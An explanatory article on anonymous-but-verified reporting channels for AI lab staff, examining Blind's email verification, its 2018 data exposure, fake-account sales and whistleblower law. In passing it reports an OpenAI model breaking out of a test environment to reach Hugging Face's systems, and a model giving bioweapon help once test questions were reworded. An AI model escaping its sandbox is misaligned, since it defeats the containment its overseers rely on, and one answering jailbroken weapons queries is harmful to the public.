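# Verified but anonymous reporting channels for AI lab employees: Blind's design and what whistleblower law would need to add

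## Why would AI lab employees want a channel that knows they are employees but not who they are?

A verified but anonymous reporting channel lets people show that they belong to a group, such as a company's staff, without revealing who they are. Blind, a commercial workplace forum, checks users' corporate email addresses so that readers can trust that a post about a company comes from someone who works there. Its owner says it cannot connect those addresses with posts. A similar channel might carry safety warnings from inside AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

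Labs test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and keep much of what they learn private. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that the companies have a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. At the time, the labs had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories argued that until governments oversee the labs effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

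### Two needs that pull against each other

Suppose an engineer at a lab helps test whether a new model could assist in making a biological weapon. The model refuses, and the company records a pass and schedules the release. The engineer doubts the result because the testers asked each question only once, in plain terms, and when she reworded a few of them, the model answered in useful detail. Her manager listened to her concerns but changed nothing. She wants someone with the authority to reopen the matter to review it, and she wants to keep her job.

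An AI lab employee who reports a problem needs the recipient to know that the report comes from an insider. Anyone, including a competitor or a crank, can write an unsigned message claiming that a lab botched a safety test, and a recipient who cannot tell the difference will sensibly set most such messages aside. The employee could prove that she works there by giving her name, but she wants to withhold it. She therefore needs a channel with both an authenticity guarantee, which assures readers that a report comes from a real employee, and an anonymity guarantee, which assures her that nobody can connect the report with her name. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone, since a signed letter gives the first and an unlocked suggestion box comes close to giving the second.

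The usual reporting arrangements trade proof of employment against anonymity. *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* (Transparency International, 2017) defines reporting as confidential when reporters give their names on condition that nobody reveals them without consent. The recipient can then verify that the reporter is an employee, but the reporter depends on whoever knows the name to be discreet and not to be compelled to disclose it. In anonymous reporting, no one has the name. Pseudonymous reporting is a variant in which the reporter keeps one invented name or case number across several messages, so the recipient can ask questions and know that the same person is answering. A hotline with a mailbox for replies works this way, even if the company calls it anonymous. Neither an anonymous nor a pseudonymous report proves by itself that an employee wrote it.

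Some experienced safety bodies reject anonymous reports. CIRAS, a British safety-reporting service that began in 1996, accepts only confidential ones, reasoning that nobody can ask an anonymous reporter questions or tell them how the company responded. A mailbox for replies solves most of this problem, but it doesn't replace CIRAS's analysts, who talk a concern through with the reporter and make sure nothing in it could identify the reporter before passing it on.

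That editing matters because the content of a report can identify its writer, however carefully the channel handles email addresses. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011), a draft set of technical definitions, describes an anonymous person as "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". For a reporting channel, the anonymity set is everyone who could have written a given report, as far as an investigator can tell. If the engineer complains that her lab rushes its releases, the set may include most of the research staff. If she describes how testers worded particular questions in a particular test, the set shrinks to the few people who worked on that test, and her manager, who has already heard the complaint, could probably identify her immediately.

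Employees' anonymity also depends on the channel operator, which runs the system and holds its data. The operator may be the employer, a vendor, a nonprofit, a forum company or a public authority, and it can leak or hand over only the data it has kept.

### Four places to take a concern

The engineer could begin with an internal channel. OpenAI's staff, for example, can take a safety concern to the company's compliance team or to its Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), compliance staff review the concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee. By reporting internally, she discloses nothing to outsiders and reaches people who understand the test and could rerun it, but those people work for the company whose decision she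 is questioning.

A regulator does not have that conflict of interest, and may be able to demand documents. In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a state portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). But an official reading an unsigned complaint about the wording of test questions may be unable to tell whether its author has ever worked at a lab.

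She could also go to a third party, such as a nonprofit, a lawyer or a journalist. Press attention can make a company act very quickly, as it did with OpenAI in May 2024. But journalists often confirm that a source is genuine by learning who the source is, and the source is then confidential but no longer anonymous.

That leaves a forum of colleagues like Blind. Readers there may know the test, and others who saw the same thing can say so. But nobody there has a duty to investigate, and her managers may be reading.

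### Dangers that break no law

The engineer could sign her report if the law reliably protected her from dismissal, but often it would not, because whistleblower statutes were developed for employees who catch an employer breaking the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed its own AI statute, discusses a case similar to hers. Internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get around its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, and the company releases it anyway. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the main whistleblower statute in the state where most of the labs are headquartered, would not protect an employee who reported this to the government unless the company had also violated a law or regulation. The statute is otherwise strong, covering private as well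 as public employees and reports made inside the company as well as to an agency.

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers through separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food production, but so far none covers AI workers. Trade-secret law offers only limited protection. According to LawAI, a federal statute has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would seem not to cover disclosing a worrying test result about a lawful product.

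A few statutes reach further. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar standard but covers only government employees. California's SB 53, which took effect after LawAI wrote, protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. Even with these laws, protection can be uncertain. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body. Employees who cannot tell in advance whether the law would protect them have a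 good reason to report anonymously.

### The non-disparagement dispute and the Right to Warn letter

The public demand for an anonymous process grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. OpenAI's standard exit papers included a non-disparagement clause. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, such a clause can forbid criticism that is true and reveals nothing confidential. Departing staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to forfeit shares he valued at roughly US$1.7 million, according to a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted.

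*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), gives the sequence of events. On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign, and said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms of the agreement. People who signed could never criticise OpenAI in public or acknowledge that the agreement existed, so outsiders did not hear of it until somebody declined to sign. The day after the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. The company also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard papers and to release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, but Vox reported that he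 and other senior leaders had known of it and approved it.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed these agreements. With that many possible authors, a post describing the clause by a verified but unnamed OpenAI employee would not have identified its writer, and no one would have had to risk a fortune to make the clause public. This is close to the most favorable case for a design like Blind's. The engineer with the doubtful test result would not have so many other possible authors to hide among.

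The letter followed on 4 June, with Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, among its organisers. The signatories called on AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism. They would "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would support a culture of open criticism, so long as employees respected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public.

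William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name, explained the reasoning behind its anonymous process in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. An employee with a serious concern may have reason to distrust the company's leadership, which has an incentive to play problems down. Anonymity protects the employee from retaliation, and sending the report to outsiders and the board at the same time lets someone without a stake in the answer evaluate it. His example of a bad design is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

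"Verifiably anonymous" most naturally means that employees can check that nobody is able to identify them. The signatories did not say how a board or a regulator would know that an anonymous report came from an employee, which is the question Blind's email check addresses. On their own list, six of the thirteen signed as "Anonymous" with a note that they worked or had worked at OpenAI, and readers had some reason to believe the note because the other seven signed openly. All four current OpenAI employees on the list withheld their names, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they feared retaliation.

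The labs made their biggest changes to contracts. According to AIWI, Anthropic also began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against people who raise safety concerns. Change is harder to see in anonymous reporting. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing to the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, before the letter appeared. The company published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. The current version covers safety concerns even when no one has broken a law, and in it OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But Integrity Line reports go to the company's own compliance team, whereas Saunders wanted each report to go to the board, a regulator and an independent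 body at the same time.

An engineer who ran one test among many has more reason to stay anonymous than a prominent researcher, because the engineer has much less to bargain with. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, describes a small elite who criticise their employers' decisions in public, in a labour market where the most sought-after researchers can command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The same autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled information, while *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) attributes the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

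A reporting channel for an AI lab employee has to protect her against court orders, retaliation and the ease of identifying someone in a small workforce. A court may order the operator to produce whatever it holds about her. Her employer may guess that she wrote the report and punish her for it. She may then struggle to prove that she made a report, since, as Transparency International notes, an anonymous reporter can lack documents that link her to the disclosure. And if only five people saw the test she reported on, an investigator may be able to identify her without asking the operator for anything.

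## How does Blind check that someone is an employee, and what does it say it forgets?

Blind grew out of an anonymous in-house forum at Naver, South Korea's biggest technology company, where Blind's chief executive, Sunguk Moon, had worked. In Intercom's *Blind co-founder Kyum Kim on the hidden power of anonymity*, a 2020 interview, Kim said the forum appealed to people because they didn't know one another's rank and had no team or agenda to protect. Moon and Kim met at TMON, an online retailer that went from about ten employees to a thousand in two years, and they saw colleagues become afraid to speak as the company added layers of management. The Naver forum depended on Naver and has since closed. According to HRD's *How firm offers employee insights that won't come up*, the founders chose to run Blind as an outside business serving many companies.

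Every's *Blind Ambition* dates Blind's founding in South Korea to 2013 and its American version to 2015. To recruit the first American users, Kim rented an apartment next to Amazon's Seattle campus, invited employees to parties and explained how Blind hides identities. He told HRD that everything depends on trust, because Blind asks people to enter their work email address in an unfamiliar product. Blind's App Store listing now claims more than ten million members. Almost none of them have met Kim, so they have to rely on what the company publishes about its system.

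### Signing up

A new user enters a work email address and types the code sent there into the app. Blind then disconnects the address from the account, and the user continues under a username, as WorkLife's *Why big-tech employees are flocking to anonymous professional network Blind* (2022) describes. Lazyweb's *blind Onboarding*, a catalogue of the app's screens, shows that the user next chooses a password on a screen warning that Blind cannot recover it. Blind then asks which job roles and topics interest the user, down to specialties such as embedded systems. It uses the answers to select posts, so it presumably keeps the answers with the account, where they roughly describe the person's job.

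On the same screens, users can also choose to sign in through Apple, Google or LinkedIn. With Google, the user signs in through their employer's Google Workspace domain (Google's email and document service for businesses), and Google confirms that the account belongs to that domain. Business Insider described verification through LinkedIn in 2019. Someone with only a personal email address can read some of the site but cannot post.

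Members can post in public channels or in a private channel for their own company, which opens once at least 30 of its employees have verified, according to Every. The employer's name appears next to the username on each post. Users can change their username once a day, which makes it hard for readers to follow one author over time. Blind's servers still have to recognize the account after a name change, or the user could not log in.

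The warning about passwords follows from the separation of address and account. An ordinary website handles a forgotten password by emailing a link to the address it has on file. If Blind has no address on file for an account, it cannot send that link, and the user must open a new account with the same work email. Kim told HRD that Blind cannot send its members a newsletter for the same reason.

Losing these conveniences is some evidence that the separation is real, because a company would not normally give up its mailing list without a reason. But an outsider can see only that Blind does not reset passwords, and a company that had secretly kept the link between addresses and accounts could also refuse resets.

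Public descriptions of what happens to the address also conflict. According to the App Store listing, Blind verifies users without "storing emails", and Kim told HRD that Blind deletes the work address after sign-up. According to Blumble, a directory of websites, Blind says it encrypts the addresses and stores them separately from account information. Blumble is a secondhand source, and the statements may describe different years, but they cannot all be true of the same system at the same time. If Blind deletes the addresses, it has no list of members to lose, but if it stores them encrypted, anyone with the key can see which of an AI lab's staff have joined, even without knowing what each of them wrote.

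### A key in place of an address

Blind says its infrastructure is patented. *System and method for authentication* (Moon and Jeong, 2016), US patent 9,439,072 B2, describes a method for admitting people to a service as members of a group. Moon and Jeong obtained the patent for the company, and it goes back to a Korean application from November 2013.

The user's phone or computer sends an authentication server a subscription request containing a group code and information that distinguishes one group from another. If the server finds that the two match, it runs a group authentication procedure. If the user passes, the server issues a member session key to the user's device. The device includes this key in later requests, and the service responds based on the key.

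Presumably, on Blind the group is a company, the distinguishing information is something like the part of an email address after the @ sign, and the authentication procedure is the emailed code. After that, the key takes the place of a name or address. A music venue does something similar when the doorman checks identity cards and hands out wristbands. The bar staff look only at the wristband, so they can serve a customer without learning her name.

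Blind's method keeps users anonymous as long as its authentication server doesn't record which email address received which key. The server handles the address and issues the key, and nothing in that exchange prevents it from recording the two together. Anyone who obtained such a record could work out who posted what. Moon and Jeong claim in their patent that the method can prevent the disclosure of information about users. Whether it does so in practice depends on what the server records, and the patent is not evidence of what software Blind runs years later.

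### What the employer and others can see

Blind is one of several parties that handle traces of a sign-up. Another is the employer, whose mail system receives the verification email. Kuhs (2021), in *Blind Leading the Blind*, a law journal note on the app, cites a warning that a company's IT staff can flag accounts that employees open with their work addresses. Even if Blind deletes the address, the record stays in the employer's logs.

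| Who | What they can learn | What they would still need to connect a name with a post |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The address during the check; afterwards the account's posts, searches and stated interests, and the network address of each connection | A record of which address opened which account, or a network address that leads to one person |
| The employer's mail administrators | Which mailbox received a message from Blind, at what time, and the code in it | The username, or a post whose timing or content fits the owner of the mailbox |
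| The office network's administrators | Which device contacted Blind, when, and how much data it sent; encryption normally hides the text | A post that appeared just as the device was sending data |
| Google or LinkedIn, if the user signs in that way | That a particular account signed in to Blind | The username, or a post that fits |
| Other users | The employer's name, the username and whatever the post gives away | Enough detail in the post to recognize the author |

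A message from Blind in somebody's mailbox is weak evidence on its own. It shows that someone typed that address into Blind's form, which anybody could do with a colleague's address. The evidence is even weaker at a company where Blind is popular, because an investigator who searched the mail logs would find a very long list of recipients. In 2022 Blind told WorkLife that more than one in five employees of the big technology companies used it at least once a month, and it counted 124,000 registered users at Amazon.

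An AI lab is far smaller. Suppose the engineer from the previous section, who doubts her lab's bioweapons test, joins Blind the evening after her manager turns her down and posts about the test two days later. The lab's mail logs may show only three verification messages that week, and hers may be the only one sent to somebody who worked on the test. The logs would not prove that she wrote the post, but her employer would know whom to question first. If she had joined a year earlier, when many of her colleagues were joining to compare salaries, the same log entry would be almost useless to her employer.

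The employer can also stop staff from joining by work email by setting its mail filter to reject everything from Blind's domain. Existing members can keep posting, since Blind no longer needs their addresses, but they cannot get back in if they forget their passwords. Signing in through Google does not avoid the problem, because administrators of a company's Google Workspace can see and block the outside apps that staff connect to.

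The office network is easier to avoid, since a member who uses her own phone on a mobile connection leaves no trace on it. On a company laptop, the encryption listed in the table may not help, because monitoring software can record the text before the browser encrypts it.

Other users see the least technical data, but they may know the author. Blind's culture encourages people to give identifying details. Members commonly state their total pay, and Every quotes posts from a DoorDash engineer on $400,000 a year and a Meta employee on $850,000. A colleague on the same team could identify an author from an exact figure, a job title and an office location. Managers can read the posts too, and Blind's spokesman told WorkLife he had heard of executives checking company channels before all-hands meetings.

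Employers can also buy data about the discussion. In 2022, according to WorkLife, ten companies were paying a couple of thousand dollars a month for figures on how active their staff were and which keywords were trending among them. Blind removed usernames from posts and comments before passing them on, and companies could not pay to have posts taken down. *블라인드, AI로 구성원 이탈 신호 미리 알려준다* (백, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, reported on a new service, Blind AI, that lets companies watch for signs that staff are about to leave, with the assurance that anonymity is preserved. None of this requires Blind to know anyone's name, but a post can still contain identifying details after the username is removed. Kim described the business to Intercom as an ally to employees and an adviser to companies, and a lab employee with something serious to report would have reason to consider its role as an adviser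 to companies.

### Why hashing an address hides little

Instead of keeping or deleting an address, some services store a hash of it. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. Grapevine (2024), a workplace chat app, says it stores "one-way hashed and salted strings" of its users' phone numbers and email addresses.

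In *メールデータベースをハッシュ化することは可能ですか?* ("Is it possible to hash the email database?"), a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, a forum owner wanted to hash users' email addresses in order to be like Blind. The owner hoped that hashing each address after verification would prevent even the forum's operators from seeing it, and accepted that password resets would stop working. But a forum that kept a hash beside each account could still offer resets, because when a user typed the address again, the software could hash it, find the matching account and send the link. An investigator could identify an account's owner the same way, by hashing possible addresses and checking for a match.

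Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and an investigator obtains the hash stored beside the account that posted about a safety test. Staff addresses usually follow a pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, and the employer has the complete list anyway. Without reversing the hash function, the investigator can hash all 5,000 addresses and look for the one that matches. An ordinary laptop can compute more than a million hashes a second with a common fast function, so the search takes a few thousandths of a second.

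Hashing works much better for strong passwords than for employees' email addresses because there are too many possible passwords to try. A random password of 16 letters and digits is one of more than 10^28 possibilities, while an employee's address is one of 5,000.

Salting adds a random value to each address before hashing and stores that value with the result. Two services then hold different strings for the same address, and an attacker cannot prepare a table of hashes in advance. To identify all 5,000 members, the attacker might have to try each candidate address against each record, but those 25 million hashes still take under half a minute. Identifying the author of one post takes 5,000 hashes, the same number as without salting. A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little more, since at a tenth of a second per hash, the search for one author takes a little over eight minutes.

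Adding a secret key to the hashes protects users from thieves much better than from the company itself. If the operator mixes the key into every hash and keeps it on a separate machine, a thief who copies only the database cannot test candidates. The operator still can, and so can anyone who steals the key or can compel the operator to use it.

Deleting the address, and any hash of it, removes the record that anyone trying to identify a user would look for. The deletion has to extend to backups, server logs and any outside firm that sends the verification emails, since each may hold copies. Timestamps can also link an address to an account, even when the two are stored in separate databases. If one log shows that Blind sent a code to an engineer at 9:14, another shows that a new account from her lab appeared at 9:15, and nobody else from the lab joined that morning, anyone with both logs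 can tell that the account is hers.

Deletion could also let one employee run several accounts. If Blind keeps no trace of an address, it cannot recognize one that has already been used to open an account. Blind's remedy for a lost password is to sign up again with the same work email, and if the link between email and account is really gone, Blind cannot find the old account to close it. Readers therefore can't rule out that three accounts from the same lab confirming one another's story belong to one person.

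### What the company name beside a post establishes

Readers rely heavily on Blind's employer label. Fortune (2022), for example, quoted a post complaining about Goldman Sachs's office-attendance policy and attributed it to an anonymous Goldman Sachs employee. But entering the correct code shows only that somebody could read a particular mailbox at the company's domain when they signed up.

Usually that person is an employee, but companies also give mailboxes to contractors and interns, and several people may share one. A company also controls its own email domain, so it can create as many mailboxes as it likes and verify an account with each. Some sign-up systems split the code between the user's browser and the email so that someone who only intercepts the email can't use it, but this doesn't stop an administrator who starts the sign-up himself. A lab that wanted to bury a safety complaint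 on Blind could fill the thread with posts from apparently independent colleagues saying the test was fine.

The label also goes out of date when someone leaves the company. They lose their work mailbox but may keep their Blind account, because Blind can't tell that the mailbox has closed if it really no longer has the address. To keep labels current, Blind would have to ask members to verify again from time to time, and each new check would put another message in the employer's mail logs.

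The email domain also doesn't show what a person does. A recruiter and a researcher at the same lab get the same label, though only the researcher is likely to have seen a safety test. If a lab belongs to a larger company and uses its email domain, the label might not identify the lab either. A system could issue narrower labels, such as "works on model evaluations", but each would shrink the anonymity set.

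A real employee can still be wrong or lie. Kim argues that verification helps because colleagues with the same label can credibly correct false claims. He told Intercom that when a Microsoft employee criticizes a manager, colleagues often reply that they know the manager and the criticism isn't true. In 2022 a Robinhood employee noticed that their manager had cancelled a meeting and had a series of appointments with the head of HR, and concluded on Blind that layoffs were coming. The layoffs came within days, according to Blind's spokesman in WorkLife. The post was persuasive partly because of the label, but also because the employee gave the evidence and colleagues could look at the same calendars.

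Colleagues are much less able to confirm or correct a post about a restricted safety test. Most of the engineer's coworkers never saw the results, and the few who did might reveal who they are by replying. Readers could infer from the company name that she probably works, or once worked, at the lab, but they would have to judge her account of the test by the details she gave.

### Which protections depend on Blind's word

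Some of the separation between an employee's work email and Blind username doesn't depend on what Blind does with its records. The employer's mail system handles the verification code but never the username, and posts don't show readers an email address. To connect the email to the username, an employer has to get more information from Blind or infer who wrote a post from its timing and text.

Blind itself, however, receives every address typed into the form in readable form, because it needs the address to send the code. When Kim told Intercom that the best way to build an anonymous platform is "to make the users anonymous to us", he was describing what the company does after it receives the address. It could keep the address instead. Blind's "cannot" is accurate only if the company first decided not to record the link, and followed that decision for every user and every backup.

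Blind does not publish its code, so outsiders cannot inspect even the intended design. Publishing the code would not prove that the servers were running it. *Blind*, a short business case from Harvard's D3, repeats the company's statement that it cannot trace activity to an email address, then says it is uncertain how well the app lives up to this. Some methods require less trust. Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar, for example, study proofs of account ownership that neither the mail server nor the party checking the proof can use to track the person.

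Even if Blind deleted the address completely, other data would remain. In its App Store privacy label, which it fills in itself, Blind says it may collect contact information, identifiers, search history and usage data without linking them to the user's identity. "Contact information" may mean only the work address during the check. Blind also says it may use usage data to track people across other companies' apps and websites. That is common in a free app with advertising, but it is more collection than a channel for safety reports needs. Even if Blind does not link an identifier to a name, somebody with other records may be able to.

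If Blind keeps its promise to delete every trace of the link between a user's email address and account, that user is protected for good, because a new owner, a thief or a court cannot later get the link from Blind. This doesn't protect people who join later, since Blind could start keeping the link tomorrow and its sign-up screens would look the same. Users also can't check whether Blind deleted their own links. Outsiders had a rare chance to compare the promise with the data in 2018, when Blind left some users' information exposed. The later sale of false accounts has tested the authenticity guarantee.

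## Have Blind's two guarantees held in practice?

The most serious known failure of Blind's anonymity guarantee came to light in December 2018, when a security researcher known as Mossab H found one of the company's servers open to anyone on the internet. The data included members' work email addresses in plain text, which Blind had said it did not keep. Mossab H gave access to Zack Whittaker, a TechCrunch reporter, who contacted Blind on 19 December. The company then took the data down.

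### A log that kept the addresses

Blind failed to secure a dashboard for viewing internal data. AppleInsider's *Whistleblowing app Blind admits security lapse exposed messaging data* reports that anyone could use it to watch a live stream of logins, posts and comments, including private ones. According to Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was ‘Our Mistake’*, the company said it had transferred the data to a test environment while improving a troubleshooting program, and would normally have deleted or encrypted it immediately. The data covered people who had signed up or logged in between 1 November and 19 December. Blind estimated that this was about 10 per cent of its users, but would not say how many users it had.

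Kim, who ran Blind's American business, said the logs did not represent how the company stored data in its main database. That may well be true, but a debugging log can hold an address that the main database never keeps. The logs also exposed people who had only logged in. If members typed their work addresses to log in, even those who had joined years earlier gave Blind a new copy to record each time.

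The log being temporary doesn't help much, because Blind could delete only its own copy, not any that others had made while the server was open. Kim said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen or misused the data, but at the time the company was still checking who had opened it.

The exposure revealed who used Blind, since a work address usually contains its owner's name. It is less clear whether it also revealed who wrote what. According to a summary by LinuxSecurity, TechCrunch found no comments or messages linked to addresses, but did find addresses linked to members who had not yet posted. If those records also identified the members' accounts, anyone with a copy could have matched their later posts to their addresses.

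The passwords could also have linked names to posts. The server stored them as hashes made with MD5, which experts have long considered insecure, and Whittaker recovered several with a public website. Someone with a member's address and password could presumably have logged in as that member and read everything posted from the account, though none of the coverage describes anyone doing this. Blind replied that its real database used stronger methods than MD5, but a member's password is the same in both places, so a weak hash in a test log can still expose it. Blind also said that the tokens in the data belonged to an outside security product and could not open accounts.

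Kim told Gizmodo that Blind could not identify anyone "even with full access to our servers". But for those seven weeks, someone with full access could at least have read a list of members' work email addresses. The reports differ on how Blind warned the people affected. Gizmodo describes push notifications, which an app can send without an email address, while AppleInsider describes emails, which Blind could have sent only if it had the addresses.

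### A police officer's account for 50,000 won

The best-known failure of the authenticity guarantee came in South Korea. On the morning of 21 August 2023, a man who had never worked for the police posted on Blind, under a label naming the National Police Agency as his employer, that he would stab someone that night at Gangnam Station in Seoul. He deleted the post within about three minutes, but screenshots spread and the head of the national police ordered a swift investigation. The Korea Times' *Man apprehended for uploading knife rampage threat* reports that police arrested an office worker in his thirties near his home at 8:32 the next morning.

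The man had bought the account in mid-July for 50,000 won, or about US$40. The Asia Business Daily's *Blind Police Account Murder Threat Post... 30-Year-Old Creator Arrested* reports that the seller, a 35-year-old IT worker, created and sold 100 accounts in the names of large companies and public bodies between late June and early August. He charged 40,000 to 50,000 won for each and earned about 5 million won. Police found about 100 more accounts created by the same method and asked Blind for information about them.

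Police said only that the seller had passed Blind's check with made-up email accounts, using his knowledge of programming and email security. The emailed code should stop anyone who cannot read a mailbox at the employer's domain. Presumably he either obtained the code without such a mailbox or got Blind to accept an address that did not belong to the employer. Before police announced his arrest, The Asia Business Daily's *Blind for Buying and Selling Accounts... Impersonation Leads to 'Handcuffs', Trustworthiness 'Plummets'* had suggested that someone might copy a company's domain and verify from the copy, or break into a real work mailbox. According to the police, Blind has since blocked the seller's method, but neither Blind nor the police have publicly explained the flaw.

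The speed of the arrest alarmed other users, who wondered whether Blind had identified the man to police. Police refused to say how they found him. Blind's representative said the company stored no subscriber information and that police had caught the man before it could formally reply to their request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is Blind Really Guaranteeing Anonymity?*. Both statements could be true. He had bought his account from a stranger who advertised on trading sites, and police may have found him through the payment or the messages between them, a trail that most Blind members don't leave. A Seoul court later sentenced him to one year in prison, suspended for two years, and 240 hours of community service, as The Asia Business Daily's *Impersonating Police Officer with "Knife Attack" Post* reports.

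In its 2023 coverage of Blind's response, The Asia Business Daily reported that the company keeps members' addresses rather than deleting them, encrypted so that its own administrators cannot recover them. Blind also told the newspaper that when it confirms an abnormal registration, it bans the email user from signing up again. To enforce such a ban, Blind has to recognize the address if someone enters it again, so it must keep something derived from the address, at least for the people it bans.

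Whether Blind can block the email address behind a banned account depends partly on how it found the account. If the registration looked odd, Blind can block the address without knowing which account it opened. But if Blind catches a member selling an account, it would need to trace the account back to the address, and it says it has no way to do that.

Even a perfect email check would not stop an employee from selling a genuine account. In the week of the arrest, The Asia Business Daily found five chat rooms offering Blind accounts, including one selling a large company's label for 30,000 won. Doctors' accounts were far more expensive. The Asia Business Daily's *Women Easily Seduced, Doctor Account Sold for 3 Million Won* says that buyers probably want accounts for dating, covert marketing or opinion polling. Selling an account is illegal in South Korea, even with the owner's consent. Blind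 says it regularly looks for impostors and permanently blocks them.

At these prices, a competitor or prankster might be able to buy a false employee label for about US$40 and use it to post an invented safety scandal about a lab. An official or journalist who reads a post alleging a scandal can treat the label as a reason to look further, but would need evidence from inside the lab before acting on the post.

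### The search for the LH author

Police made a more determined attempt to identify a Blind user in March 2021. Staff at the Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH), a state-owned developer, had been publicly accused of speculating in land. On 9 March, someone with an LH label mocked the critics on Blind, writing that people would forget in a month or two, that he or she would go on speculating under a borrowed name, and that anyone who didn't like it should quit their job. LH filed a criminal complaint that included defamation and insult, according to Lee's article *"To Penetrate or Block" Police vs Blind*.

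The police assigned ten officers to search LH's headquarters and Blind's Seoul office on 17 March. According to Park's *"If You Don't Like It, Quit" Anonymous Community TeamBlind Office 'Empty'*, the officers searched LH but found that Blind's registered address was an empty office. They found the real office about two kilometres away after six in the evening, when the staff had gone home. They then emailed the warrant to Blind's headquarters in California and asked for cooperation. Blind said it had little to give them because it did not store anything that could identify the author, including IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection.

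The police never identified the author, according to The Asia Business Daily's 2023 report. This is the best public evidence that Blind's design can withstand an investigation, since a national scandal gave the police strong reason to persist. But it is unclear whether anyone examined Blind's servers. The police missed the Seoul office on the day of the search, and a South Korean warrant sent by email may not bind an American company. The police may have failed because Blind had no useful data or because they could not make Blind hand over what it had.

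The post also gave them few clues about its author. Any LH employee could have written it, so the anonymity set may have included the whole staff. It may even have included outsiders. The press and the police inferred from the label that the author was a current or former employee, but the sale of police accounts two years later showed how unreliable that inference could be.

The officers could have learned from LH's mail logs which staff had received a verification email from Blind, but they did not disclose what they seized at LH.

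### What employers have tried

Uber reportedly blocked Blind. In early 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and employees joined Blind in large numbers to discuss it. More than 3,000 of Uber's 11,000 staff joined, according to The Investor. Some told Blind that the app had stopped working in the office. Jung Young-joon, one of Blind's founders, said a company could block the app on its Wi-Fi but that he could not verify that Uber had done so. AppleInsider later reported the block as a fact. Employees at Tesla, 2,100 of whom had signed up by then, had a similar suspicion, according to Business Insider's *Tesla employees are complaining that the company is trying to block Blind*.

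Employees can easily get around a block on office Wi-Fi with a mobile connection, but the block may discourage those with the least experience of hiding their activity.

A Facebook employee complained of transphobic messages on Blind from colleagues who said the employee should be fired. Facebook told Gizmodo that it investigates all complaints but could not identify the posters because they were anonymous on another company's service. If that is right, Blind kept its users anonymous from a large technology company that had a reason to identify them, though here it protected people who were harassing a colleague.

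A South Korean lawsuit that ended in October 2026 shows what can happen to a suspect when the forum does not settle who wrote a post. *손가락욕 블라인드 네가 올렸지!* ("You posted the middle finger on Blind!", Herald Business, 2026) reports that in July 2024 somebody posted a photograph of a commuter-bus passenger who had put a bag on the next seat, with a raised middle finger covering the passenger's face. The passenger had been quarrelling with a colleague over seats since the previous October, suspected him of the post, and confronted him the next day. The colleague said he had deleted it and was sorry. The passenger sued him for about 16 million won and filed a criminal complaint.

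Their employer questioned the colleague four times and found no breach of its ethics rules. Blind had permanently suspended the account that published the photograph, so the colleague showed that his was a different one by logging in to it in front of company staff. He told the court that he had apologized only to get away from the passenger, who was pulling his arm and blocking his path. The judges found this believable. The passenger lost in two courts, and prosecutors dropped the criminal case.

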